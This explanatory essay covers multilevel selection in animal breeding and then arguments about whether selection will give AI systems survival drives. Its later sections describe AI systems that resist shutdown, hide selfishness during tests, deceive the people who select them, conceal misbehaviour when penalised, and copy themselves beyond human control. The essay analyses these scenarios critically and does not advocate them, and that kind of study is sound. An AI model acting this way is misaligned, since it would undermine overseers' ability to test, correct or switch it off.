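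The last row of the table is roughly the product of the two above it. If the hens had lived longer but laid at the old rate, each would have produced about 181 eggs (348 × 0.52). So nearly two-thirds of the increase came from hens living longer, and the rest from faster laying.

Generations 2 and 6 lived in different years, which weakens the comparison. Cannibalism is very sensitive to conditions, and Ellen and colleagues found survival differences of around 20 per cent between hens of the same generation at two locations. Some of the fall in mortality may therefore not have been genetic. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, avoided this problem by observing three stocks side by side: the selected line after seven generations, the unselected control and a commercial strain. In shared cages the selected hens had significantly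 better plumage than either of the others, which suggests less pecking.

### Why the best layer may be a bully

Nobody can easily tell which hen laid which egg in a shared cage. According to Muir, commercial breeders therefore tested hens in individual cages, where a hen's effect on others could not be observed, and made little progress.

Ellen and colleagues set out the theory. A hen's genes have a direct effect on her own record, *D*, and a social effect on each of her cage-mates, *S*. In a cage of *n* hens, the total effect of her genes on the population's output is

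*D* + (*n* − 1)*S*.

Suppose a gene for bullying lets a hen lay 10 more eggs a year by taking more of the feed, while each of her eight cage-mates lays 3 fewer. The cage loses 14 eggs a year in total (10 − 24), but the bully lays 13 more than each peaceful cage-mate. A breeder who always keeps the best layers will spread the gene, and once every hen carries it, each lays 14 fewer eggs a year than before.

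Relatedness changes the result because a bully's sisters may carry the same gene. By Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads under selection of individual hens if 10 − 24*r* is positive, where *r* is the relatedness of cage-mates.

| Cage-mates | Which hens breed | The bullying gene |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers (*r* = 0) | Best individual layers | Spreads (+10) |
| Half-sisters (*r* = ¼) | Best individual layers | Spreads more slowly (+4) |
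| Full sisters (*r* = ½) | Best individual layers | Declines (−2) |
| Any | Every hen in the best cages | Declines |

The gene and its effects are the same in every row. Only the housing and the breeder's rule differ.

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, who interviewed Muir for ProSocial World, gives a more dramatic account of the hen experiment. Wilson says Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage of nine, which produced a strain so violent that only three hens in one cage survived. The summary of Muir's 1996 paper describes only the group-selected line and the unselected control. Wilson's version also requires knowing which hen laid which egg, and Muir says in the same interview that this was the problem breeders had.

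Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) state in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that individual selection reduced the hens' survival. In Craig and Muir's comparison, the commercial strain came closest to individual selection, but it also had a different ancestry, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the breeding method.

The quail experiment gives cleaner evidence. Muir and colleagues raised quail 16 to a cage and bred from those estimated to have the best genes for weight at 43 days, counting any bird that died as weighing nothing. Each cage held half-siblings in one line and birds from different families in the other. Everything else was the same, including the formula for choosing parents. Over about 17 overlapping rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed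 ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 in the mixed ones.

The formula had no explicit term for effects on neighbours, but in a family cage a bird's neighbours were its relatives, so their records reflected whether it pecked them. Muir and colleagues' estimates imply a heritable variance of about 223 in a bird's total effect on weight, against 25 in its effect on its own weight, so most of the variance selection could use came from how the birds treated one another.

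### Breeding for long life

Ellen and her colleagues also selected hens directly for survival. They kept the breeding candidates in individual cages and judged them by how long their sisters or other close relatives, with untrimmed beaks, lived in shared cages. In each generation, the line bred for long survival outlived the line bred for short survival by 26 to 29 days. The difference between the long-survival line and unselected hens was less consistent, and in one generation the long-survival line lived 12 days less than the unselected hens.

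After two rounds of selection, hens of the long-lived line showed less fear-related behaviour than the founding stock, and tests two generations later gave the same result in young and adult birds. They also reacted less strongly when someone held them still. If selection for survival had strengthened a disposition to guard against danger, the line might have become warier.

Selection for survival was measurable here and produced calmer birds, which makes sense given how the hens were dying. Their cages kept out predators, and fearfulness appears to go with the feather pecking that leads to cannibalism. In a hen run with foxes, the same selection for long life might have favoured fear.

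### Selection within and among groups

The bullying gene shows selection within groups and selection among groups pulling in opposite directions. George Price, who also clarified Fisher's theorem, found an equation that separates the two. For groups of equal size, if offspring inherit the trait exactly,

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*)].

Here *z* is an individual's trait and *w* its number of offspring, *Z* and *W* are their averages within a group, and *z̄* and *w̄* are their averages across the whole population. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness, has two parts. The first measures whether groups with more of the trait have more offspring per member. The second measures whether, within the average group, individuals with more of the trait have more offspring than other members. Imperfect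 inheritance would add a third part.

The best-known example comes from *Unto Others* (1998), by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, and concerns altruism. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) defines altruism in the usual way, as behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's. In the example, everyone has a baseline of 10 offspring. An altruist gives up 1 offspring and provides benefits worth 5, shared among the other 99 members of its group. One group of 100 has 20 altruists and another has 80.

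| | Group with 20 altruists | Group with 80 altruists | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Altruists before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Altruists after | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Altruists lose ground in both groups yet gain overall, because the group with more of them leaves 1,320 offspring and the other only 1,080.

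Price's equation separates the gain into the effects of selection among groups and within them. The groups' average fitnesses are 10.8 and 13.2, so the covariance among groups is 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36. The covariance within each group is −0.168. Dividing each covariance by the overall average fitness of 12 shows that selection among groups added 3.0 percentage points and selection within groups subtracted 1.4, for a net rise of 1.6.

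If the two groups stay separate, altruists keep declining in each until none remain. If the offspring mix and form new groups with 51.6 per cent altruists in each, no group has an advantage over another, and altruists fall to about 49.4 per cent in the next generation, which more than cancels the gain. Altruism lasts only if new groups keep forming with different proportions of altruists. Families differ in this way because altruists tend to have altruistic relatives, and breeders can create such groups deliberately.

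### The case against group adaptation

Before the mid-1960s, many biologists explained behaviour as being for the good of the group or species. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* gives the example of a species that lowers its birth rate in anticipation of scarcity, an idea the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had made famous. Williams attacked such explanations in *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, devoting four chapters mainly to arguing that group adaptations do not exist. Wilson (2017) quotes him on this point at the start of *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*.

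Williams argued that if most birds in a flock hold back from breeding, one that breeds as fast as it can will leave more young, and its descendants will replace the others long before the flock starves. Groups also die out and split far less often than individuals die and breed, so selection among groups has fewer chances to act. He asked biologists not to explain a trait by selection on groups if selection on individuals could explain it.

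He also separated a benefit to the group from an adaptation of the group. A herd of fast deer escapes wolves better than a herd of slow ones, but only because each deer has evolved to run for its own survival. The herd's speed is a by-product, like the spandrels under a dome. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), showed that Price's equation can miss this distinction. Suppose fast deer leave 11 offspring and slow ones 10, regardless of their herd, and that 20 per cent of one herd and 80 per cent of another are fast. The covariance is 0.09 among the herds and 0.16 within them. By the equation, 36 per cent of the change counts as selection among herds, although no deer has affected any other.

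Williams proposed a test of group selection. A population with a surplus of daughters grows faster, so strong selection among groups should lead animals to produce more females than males. The sex ratios he knew of were close to even, and he counted this against group selection. A year later, Hamilton published a list of insects and mites that produce few sons, which is the kind of bias Williams had looked for.

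Biologists can also read the wasps' sex ratios as the result of a conflict between levels of selection. When two mothers share a host, one with 50 sons among her 100 eggs outscores one with 25. But together they score 250, while two mothers with 25 sons each would together score 300. Selection within hosts therefore favours sons, selection among hosts favours daughters, and Hamilton's formula gives the balance between them. The biologist Robert Colwell made this argument in 1981, and Williams later accepted that only selection among groups could favour a surplus of females.

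### Two ways of counting

Sober and Wilson used such cases to argue that groups can be vehicles of selection, as bodies are, and that biologists had rejected group selection too hastily. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, Wilson and E. O. Wilson trace the field's theoretical disarray partly to a reluctance to revisit that rejection. E. O. Wilson had once explained social insects by kin selection. Okasha also defended selection at several levels as coherent, but insisted that biologists must show that a group's make-up causes its success.

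Many biologists answer that kin selection and multilevel selection are two ways of describing the same process. In the example, most altruists live in the altruistic group, so 67.7 per cent of an altruist's companions are altruists on average, against 32.3 per cent for a non-altruist. The difference, 0.354, is relatedness in the sense that Hamilton's rule requires. Then *rb* − *c* is 0.354 × 5 − 1, or 0.768. Multiplying this by the variance of the trait, 0.25, gives 0.192, the same result as Price's equation. The two methods differ in whether they attribute the altruists' success to their having more altruistic companions or to the success of their group.

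Researchers can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about which description shows the causes better. In a dissertation that includes an experiment on *Nasonia* wasps, Dimond distinguishes four approaches to multilevel selection and finds that they lead to different interpretations of the experiment's results.

In their 2010 critique of Hamilton's rule, Nowak, Tarnita and E. O. Wilson proposed that insect colonies began when offspring stayed at a nest worth defending. A mutation that stopped the young from leaving could then spread, and competition among colonies would shape what the workers did. They argued that workers are better seen as extensions of the queen, built by genes she passes on, than as individuals that sacrifice themselves. In a 2011 reply, Patrick Abbot and more than 100 others argued that Nowak and his co-authors had misunderstood Hamilton's theory, which they said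 needs no more special assumptions than natural selection does. They pointed to its record of predictions, including those about sex ratios. That record is strong, but the same predictions can be written in terms of groups, as the wasps show.

Views on group selection remain divided. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, a survey of undergraduate textbooks, found 33 passages on the controversy, of which two-thirds did not support multilevel selection and 9 per cent fully supported it. But *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning* describes a growing consensus that group selection is informative as part of a wider theory.

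Experiments cannot settle the dispute over group selection, because both sides expect the results. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that selection among groups had worked in every one, even against selection within groups. But the experimenters decided how to form the groups and which groups would breed, so the results don't show how often anything similar happens in nature. A 2025 field study, *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, reports that it is largely unknown how selection on individuals' social behaviour compares with selection on the structure of their groups.

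### When a group counts as adapted

In 2009 the biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen distinguished selection among groups, which they accepted, from adaptation of groups, which they thought rare. For a group to count as adapted, selection must shape its members to act as if they shared one purpose, the group's success. They showed that this holds only when there is no selection within the group, either because the members are genetically identical or because something completely prevents them from competing to reproduce.

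Altruism spreads in the altruists' groups, but by this standard the groups are not adapted, because non-altruists still outbreed altruists within each one. The cells of an animal's body come close to meeting the standard, since nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes. Honeybee colonies partly meet it in a different way. Workers can lay eggs that would become males, but other workers usually eat the eggs.

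Muir removed competition within cages by breeding or rejecting each family as a whole, so a hen could gain nothing by laying more eggs than her sisters.

### Genes that harm their carriers

Selection can also act below the level of the individual. Flour beetles carry a genetic element called *Medea*. If a mother has it, her eggs contain a poison, and only offspring that inherit the element survive. When a mother with one copy mates with a male that has none, half of their offspring die. The survivors all carry *Medea*, so the element becomes more common. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* cites experiments by Wade and Richard Beeman in which such an element spread at a rate proportional to how lethal it was to offspring without it. Once every beetle has two copies, the killing stops, and no beetle is better off than its ancestors were before *Medea* appeared.

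The mouse gene *t*, which biases sperm in its own favour, does more lasting damage. If its only harm were to sterilise males with two copies, it would settle at 70 per cent of all copies at its locus in a large, well-mixed population, and random mating would leave 49 per cent of males sterile.

Wild populations have less of the gene than such calculations predict. Lewontin explained this by selection among groups. Mice live in small family groups, and if chance leaves a group with only sterile males, the group dies out and its copies of *t* are lost. In this explanation, selection acts on genes, individuals and groups within one species, since the gene spreads while harming males, and groups without it outlast groups with too much of it. Later researchers suggested further causes, such as competition between the sperm of different males when a female mates with several.

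Muir and colleagues describe "Trojan genes", which help their carriers reproduce but make their offspring less likely to survive. If the reproductive advantage is large enough, the gene can spread until the population dies out. They suggest that selection among groups could save a species from such a gene, but only if some groups never had it, no migrants brought it to them, and every affected group died out.

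### Who forms the groups and who breeds

According to Muir and colleagues, selection among groups is most effective when groups are small, their members are close kin, migration is rare, and failed groups leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think these conditions seldom occur together in nature. Breeders can impose all of them, and Muir has said he expected to succeed for that reason when colleagues laughed at the idea.

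A forecaster using step three therefore has to identify the unit that selection makes persist. *Medea* spreads while killing beetles, and aggressive hens do well in cages whose egg output falls. In Muir's selected line, both the cages and the individual hens did well, because the breeder's rule had removed the reward for harming a neighbour. Step three is safest for animals whose survival does little harm to their neighbours, or whose neighbours don't help spread their genes. For other animals, the forecaster needs to know which ones lived together and who decided which of them reproduced, as well as that selection acted. These questions apply equally to AI systems if developers choose which ones to copy.

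These conditions can also change after selection. According to Muir, the pig-breeding company Newsham Hybrids selected its animals by group and saw rapid improvements in welfare. New owners then discarded the lines because pigs from ordinary stock attacked the peaceful pigs whenever farmers penned them together.

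## Arguments that selection will give AI systems survival drives

In Muir's hen houses, the breeder's selection rule determined whether aggressive or peaceful birds multiplied. People who apply evolutionary theory to artificial intelligence disagree about whether developers will have similar control over which AI systems reproduce, and whether that control would stop selection from producing survival drives. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, though he thought the machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us.

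### Hendrycks's four premises

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the fullest modern version of the argument in 2023. He wanted a prediction that would hold however engineers built future AI systems. He pointed out that astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone understood gravity, and suggested that researchers might similarly work out which traits selection will favour without knowing how the systems work inside. His argument has four premises.

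*AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions.* Companies, armies and individuals will adapt AI systems to their own needs, so there will be many different ones. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their training data or train new systems to imitate them. And people will copy some systems more than others. This premise is hard to dispute, and it supplies step one of the survival presumption, that selection is acting. But it establishes little by itself, because car designs, languages and musical genres also meet the conditions, as Hendrycks notes, and they have no survival drives. He acknowledges that many evolving things are harmless because they are not agents. So the danger depends on AI systems being able to act for themselves, which Lewontin's conditions do not require.

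*Competition will select which AI systems spread.* Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. Managers who check every decision will lose ground to managers who don't. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI systems less transparent. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but later systems that learn for themselves play better and are much harder to understand.

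This premise only partly supports step two, that selection explains the trait. The company deliberately gave its AI the trait by telling it not to get caught. Competition only made the trait common, just as birds spread a black coloring that some moths already had.

Hendrycks also expects selection on AI to be fast, because selection acts over generations. Its speed therefore depends on what counts as a generation. A variant with a one per cent advantage needs 920 generations to spread through a population. That would take 460 years if developers release a new model every six months, and 38 days if programs copy themselves every hour.

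*Selection tends to produce selfishness.* Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise. Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI systems that are hard to switch off. A business that relies on one program for its daily work will keep it longer than a program it can easily remove.

Step three is the claim that selection favours the survival of the individual carrying the trait. Hendrycks writes that an AI that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to spread. This is a mistake, because fitness depends on the number of copies, and a program that shuts down after producing a thousand copies has spread very well. He accepts this point in an appendix, where he explains that selfishness in his sense does not entail self-preservation, because an agent may sacrifice itself for others that carry similar information.

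His definition of selfishness is also much broader than the everyday one. It covers any behaviour that helps a system's information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over someone's job is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a person.

*The forces that sustain cooperation in animals will be weak between AI systems and people.* Animals help those who may return the favour, but people will have little to offer AI systems that outperform them at everything. Animals also help their kin, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and Hendrycks notes that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. Groups of AI systems that include people would lose to groups that don't. Hendrycks also does not want to rely on AI systems discovering morality, because that would require that reason can discover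 moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that the systems act on them.

The last premise is also part of step three, since it is meant to rule out the main exceptions to selfishness. It is a good reason to doubt that selection would make AI systems care about people. But it counts against self-preservation, because copies of one program are more alike than any two siblings, so kin selection should make them very willing to die for one another.

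| Premise | Step it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions | 1. Selection is acting | Whether the systems are agents |
| Competition selects among them | 2. Selection explains the trait | Whether design or training produced the trait |
| Selection tends to produce selfishness | 3. Selection favours the individual's survival | Whether the copy, the program or the whole line persists |
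| Cooperation with people will be weak | 3. Selection favours the individual's survival | How copies treat one another |

No premise supports step four, that the result is a general drive. Hendrycks may not need it for his conclusion, because a system that people depend on too heavily to switch off could do harm without wanting to survive. But anyone who cites him to show that AI systems will want to survive needs other support for step four.

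Hendrycks thinks the outcome is avoidable. He suggests training systems to reject harmful actions, inspecting their internal workings, and helping AI systems form coalitions that restrain dangerous ones. He also wants governments and companies to reduce the competition.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but object that these are only minimum conditions, and that a population can meet them while evolving very differently from animals. To compare such cases, they use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, which places each evolving population in a space whose dimensions include how accurately its members are copied, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals are near one corner, with the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution.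 Slime moulds, which have no sharp division between generations, are further from that corner, and so are empires that grow without reproducing.

AI systems differ from animals in how new variants arise. Cells copy DNA with at most about one error in ten billion letters, and over many generations those errors supply most of the new variation. Computers can copy a program perfectly, so new variants will come mainly from deliberate changes by people or other programs. Those changes can be large, because an engineer may replace a whole design instead of adjusting it slightly.

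Traits can also pass between AI lineages. An animal inherits its genes from its parents, but a company can borrow a technique from a competitor's model. Suppose the most successful AI on the market is good at planning and also resists being switched off. If lineages were separate, both traits would spread as that AI's descendants displaced the others. If rivals can copy the planning method alone, planning can spread without the resistance. But a rival that trains its model to imitate everything the successful one does may acquire both traits.

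These differences weaken the comparison with animals but do not settle what AI systems will be like. Bacteria, for example, exchange genes across lineages all the time, yet selection has still made many of them resistant to antibiotics. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to another dimension, whether an intelligent agent directs the process. They think an engineer can direct it both by designing the variants and by choosing among them, but that the choosing matters more.

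### Breeding and blind selection

Darwin opened the *Origin of Species* with pigeon fanciers and farmers who choose which animals to breed. He then discussed people who improve a breed unintentionally by keeping their best animals, before turning to selection in nature, where nobody chooses. All three kinds of selection satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Biologists usually call a species domesticated when people control its reproduction, a standard that house cats barely meet because most choose their own mates.

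Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument that it will act on AI systems relies on a minimal sense that includes breeding, but his evidence that it produces selfish creatures comes from lions and cuckoos, which evolved by blind selection. If the meaning changes between these premises, it does not follow that selection will make AI systems selfish.

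Boudry and Friederich use dogs as their main example of what breeding can do. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and they often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. Lewontin's conditions still hold, but selection favours something close to the opposite of selfishness. People have also bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the result of domestication depends on what the breeders want, and they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could likewise breed AI weapons for deadliness.

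Dawkins's "selfish gene" metaphor can hide the difference between natural selection and selective breeding. In its terms, cocker spaniel genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich call such talk misleading rather than false, since the breeder's taste already explains the ears.

Hendrycks had anticipated the distinction and dismissed it. He argued that people choose AI systems under pressure from competitors, so their choices mostly reflect what competition rewards, and nearly all commercial AI development might as well be called natural selection. This is a fair point about how much control people have over the choice. But competition might reward obedience, since customers who want a reliable assistant will not pay extra for one that resists being switched off.

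The dog example is also limited because wolves already had the ability to find food and avoid danger, and breeders changed how their descendants use it. A gentle spaniel still runs from a fire. Dogs therefore show that breeders can reduce aggression towards people, but not what breeding would produce in something that never had such abilities. In silkworms, strong selection has left the moth less able to look after itself. After thousands of years of domestication, the adults cannot fly, and the species depends entirely on people.

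### What breeders overlook

Selective breeding can produce spandrels, as natural selection can, because a breeder chooses among whole organisms and may get traits they did not select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and his team later reported floppy ears and patches of white fur. Some of these traits may have been present already, since the foxes came from fur farms where people had bred them for decades.

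Boudry and Friederich raise the problem themselves when they discuss how poorly engineers understand what happens inside a trained AI. For most of history, farmers similarly knew nothing about DNA, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new kinds of potato turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich reply that ignorance of the mechanism does not make selection blind, because farmers could still refuse to plant the poisonous potatoes. Their reply works if the breeder can detect the fault before it matters.

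An AI that already wants to survive and understands how people choose which systems to keep might hide its selfishness by behaving well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up a little in each generation without the developers ever noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

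How likely such a build-up is depends on the accuracy of the tests and on the systems' other qualities. Suppose developers test every system before copying it, and the tests wrongly reject 5 per cent of the harmless systems and correctly reject only 10 per cent of those that conceal a wish to survive. If the two kinds are otherwise equally useful, the concealing ones slowly decline. They spread only if their other qualities give them an advantage of more than about 5.6 per cent. With a 20 per cent advantage, they would go from one system in nine to almost a third of the population in ten rounds of testing and copying. Poor tests therefore favour concealment only if it comes with something that developers reward, which depends on whether a wish to survive would make a system better at its work.

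Competition between companies might weaken the breeders' control even if each company wanted safe products. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which have become much safer in competitive industries. Passengers care about crashes, so airlines compete on safety, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Regulators and courts added to the pressure. The same could happen with AI, but a hidden disposition is harder to notice than a crash. Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot easily list the ways it might fail, and that engineers understand reactors much better than trained models. They argue that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that selection will favour survival drives, but a weaker reply to the general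 worry that AI will be dangerous.

### Systems that reproduce without permission

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would go feral if they began copying themselves without human supervision, like a domesticated animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power and money, blind selection would take over, and they agree with Hendrycks that the result would be dangerous. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a large area and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory inside, with the winners allowed to build the next generation.

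They add that AI systems could leave human control without becoming subject to blind selection, because a sufficiently intelligent system might plan its own successors, taking over the breeder's role. The successors' drives would then depend on that system's goals. If it aimed for them to survive at all costs, it would design them to do so.

In the journal *PNAS* in 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction between a breeder scenario, in which people steer the evolution of AI systems, and an ecosystem scenario, in which the systems evolve without that control. Boudry replied in a July commentary, and they answered him. Many real cases would fall between the two scenarios. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, thousands of people decide which versions to copy and modify, but none of them controls the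 whole population. This resembles Darwin's middle case, in which farmers changed a breed without intending to.

Hendrycks and his critics therefore disagree mainly about whether selection on AI will be blind, and largely agree on what blind selection does. Boudry and Friederich describe it as "notorious for its ability to create ruthlessly selfish" agents, and expect AI systems evolving this way to develop animal-like agency. The evidence from biology supports a narrower claim, since blind selection also produced redback spiders, the mouse gene *t* and the unwary iguanas. Most animals do protect themselves before they have bred, but this depends on their taking time to grow up and being unable to produce all their young at once.

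A program that copies itself can make thousands of copies, each complete as soon as it exists. Any single instance therefore matters little to the lineage as long as others are running elsewhere. By Hamilton's rule, an instance that shares all its heritable information with its copies should accept its own deletion whenever this saves more than one equally productive copy. Selection on feral programs would probably favour making copies, keeping them in many places and avoiding anything that would destroy them all. It would strongly favour obtaining computing power if that were scarce. An instance that did everything it could to stay running would often leave fewer copies than one that used the time to copy itself.

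Step four would also remain uncertain. A program that faced one kind of detection software might evolve a way around it and still have no defense against any other. Programs that faced many different threats, and could reason about them, would be more likely to evolve a general survival drive. The concession about feral systems therefore goes further than the evidence requires, although programs that use a lot of resources and that nobody can delete would be a serious problem whether or not they had a drive to survive.

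### A model of AI systems that design their successors

Two recent mathematical models use explicit assumptions about AI instead of an analogy with animals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a population in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. That amount is the system's fitness. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, this population is still domesticated because people control which systems reproduce, although they do not control how the successors vary.

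Mutations in DNA are mostly small, and later mutations can undo them. Harris instead represents the possible programs as a branching tree. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of the programs that branch from it, and no path leads back to an earlier program.

The first result is that fitness need not rise. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, the population's fitness keeps falling, because selection has no variation to act on. A program's own fitness also doesn't determine its long-term success. Suppose program A triples in one generation but can design only successors that hold their numbers steady, while program B doubles and designs successors that also double. After five generations, A's line has grown 3-fold and B's has grown 32-fold. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's descendants the program's lineage exponent, and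 shows that lines whose exponents are too low shrink toward zero as a share of the population.

To guarantee that fitness rises, he assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only ever produces further copies of itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach, and locked programs take over. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, for example, at least a tenth of the unlocked programs' offspring are locked in each generation. The unlocked population can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation, while a locked line with the highest fitness doubles. After 20 generations, the ratio of the unlocked population to that line is at most about 12 per cent of its starting value.

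Programs that only preserve their own design come to dominate this population. They win because Harris assumed that exact copies would be available, and exact copies do not lose what earlier programs achieved. The result only appears to confirm the survival presumption, because these programs can persist forever under selection with no drive to survive.

The most worrying result is that selection can maximise deception as well as capability. Harris keeps the same locking assumption and supposes that people reward systems partly for being capable and partly for seeming better than they are, that the two rewards add together, and that each ability can improve independently of the other. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 3. A fully capable and honest line multiplies by 10 in each generation, and an equally capable line that is also fully deceptive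 multiplies by 13. After ten generations, the ratio of the honest line to the deceptive one has fallen to about 7 per cent of its starting value.

This is the best reply to the dog analogy, because people control reproduction throughout and still breed something they do not want. It depends on the assumption that deceiving people gives AI systems an advantage, and the model includes no estimate of how large that advantage is or how readily the systems would produce deceptive successors. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from fooling people.

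Even a population with nearly maximal fitness may not be safe. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can remain terrible even as the share of bad programs shrinks towards zero. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of one system's code with another's. Leaving out merging matters here because Boudry and Friederich rely partly on the tangled lineages it creates.

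### A model in which people and AI depend on each other

Hendrycks expected cooperation to fail once people had little to offer AI systems. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, worked out conditions under which cooperation might last. In their model, an *aligned* AI spends some of its resources on helping people, while a *self-directed* one spends everything on its own replication. Each line of AI systems has a heritable probability of taking the aligned action, so its members can be all aligned, all self-directed or a mixture. The systems don't reason about human welfare, and the outcome depends only on which mixture multiplies fastest in the long run.

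Helping people in general gives an AI line no advantage, because a richer or larger human population supports every line, including those that never helped. Selection can favour alignment when members of a line share a risk. They may run on the same infrastructure and use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so one fault can disable them all. If people then restore the systems that helped them, aligned lines can recover from faults that would end other lines.

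For example, suppose a self-directed system leaves three copies in a normal generation and an aligned one leaves two. In a shared failure, every self-directed system is lost, and people restore every aligned one. The table shows how much different lines grow over ten generations that include two failures.

| Aligned share of the line | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Total growth over ten generations |
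|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ×3 | ×0 | Extinct |
| 30% | ×2.7 | ×0.3 | ×254 |
| 60% | ×2.4 | ×0.6 | ×396 |
| 100% | ×2 | ×1 | ×256 |

The mixed line with 60 per cent aligned systems does best. If failures came once in ten generations, the best share would be 30 per cent, and if they came in at least a third of generations, complete alignment would do best. Selection can therefore favour any of the three outcomes in the same population, depending on how often failures occur.

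The advantage disappears if self-directed systems also recover. In the example with two failures, selection favours no alignment at all once about 43 per cent of them recover. They might recover because people restore the wrong systems or because the systems learn to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find a threshold for each in their model, so people must identify aligned systems accurately enough and AI must remain sufficiently dependent on people.

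Selection can also destroy the conditions that favoured alignment. An AI line may do better by putting resources into repairing itself than by earning human help. Even if no line does this, a growing AI population has to share a limited supply of human support, so each system gets less. People also have to check which systems deserve help, which takes effort but benefits everyone. Each person can save that effort by leaving the checking to others, and if enough people do, the incentive for alignment collapses.

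Lo and Zhao also distinguish the survival of alignment from the survival of people. Selection may maintain some helpful behaviour, but not enough to prevent human decline. If AI cannot restore itself, however, a shrinking human population makes AI more vulnerable too, and under their assumptions this keeps AI from driving humanity to extinction.

Human control does not solve this problem. If people punish self-directed systems only weakly, self-direction is still an advantage. If they punish harshly but judge inaccurately, selection may favour systems that only appear aligned or that evade the controls. Lo and Zhao cite reasoning models that learned to hide misbehaviour when developers penalised visible signs of it. If the controls end and nothing continues to reward alignment, it gradually declines.

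In Lo and Zhao's model, the outcome depends on what people reward, as Boudry and Friederich argued, but the rewards may stop working when AI no longer needs people, as Hendrycks feared. The model is less informative about survival drives, because Lo and Zhao define the self-directed systems as devoted to replication. It calculates when such behaviour would become common, not whether training would produce it.

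### Self-preservation without selection

An older argument derives survival drives from an AI system's goals rather than from selection. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so if it understands this, it has a reason to resist. The same applies to almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich quote his conclusion that AI systems will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, including staying in operation and acquiring resources.

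Suppose a machine faces four outcomes. Three require it to stay on, and the fourth is being switched off. If its goal ranks the four at random, being switched off comes first a quarter of the time, so staying on is better for three goals in four. With 99 outcomes that require staying on, the proportion is 99 per cent. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for idealised agents that always choose the best available action.

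The calculation treats all goals as equally likely, but developers do not pick goals at random. They might train a system to value stopping when asked, and it would then often prefer being switched off. Omohundro's argument also requires the system to have goals that extend past shutdown, understand what shutdown would prevent, and be able to influence whether it happens. A program whose only goal is to answer one question gains nothing from staying on afterward.

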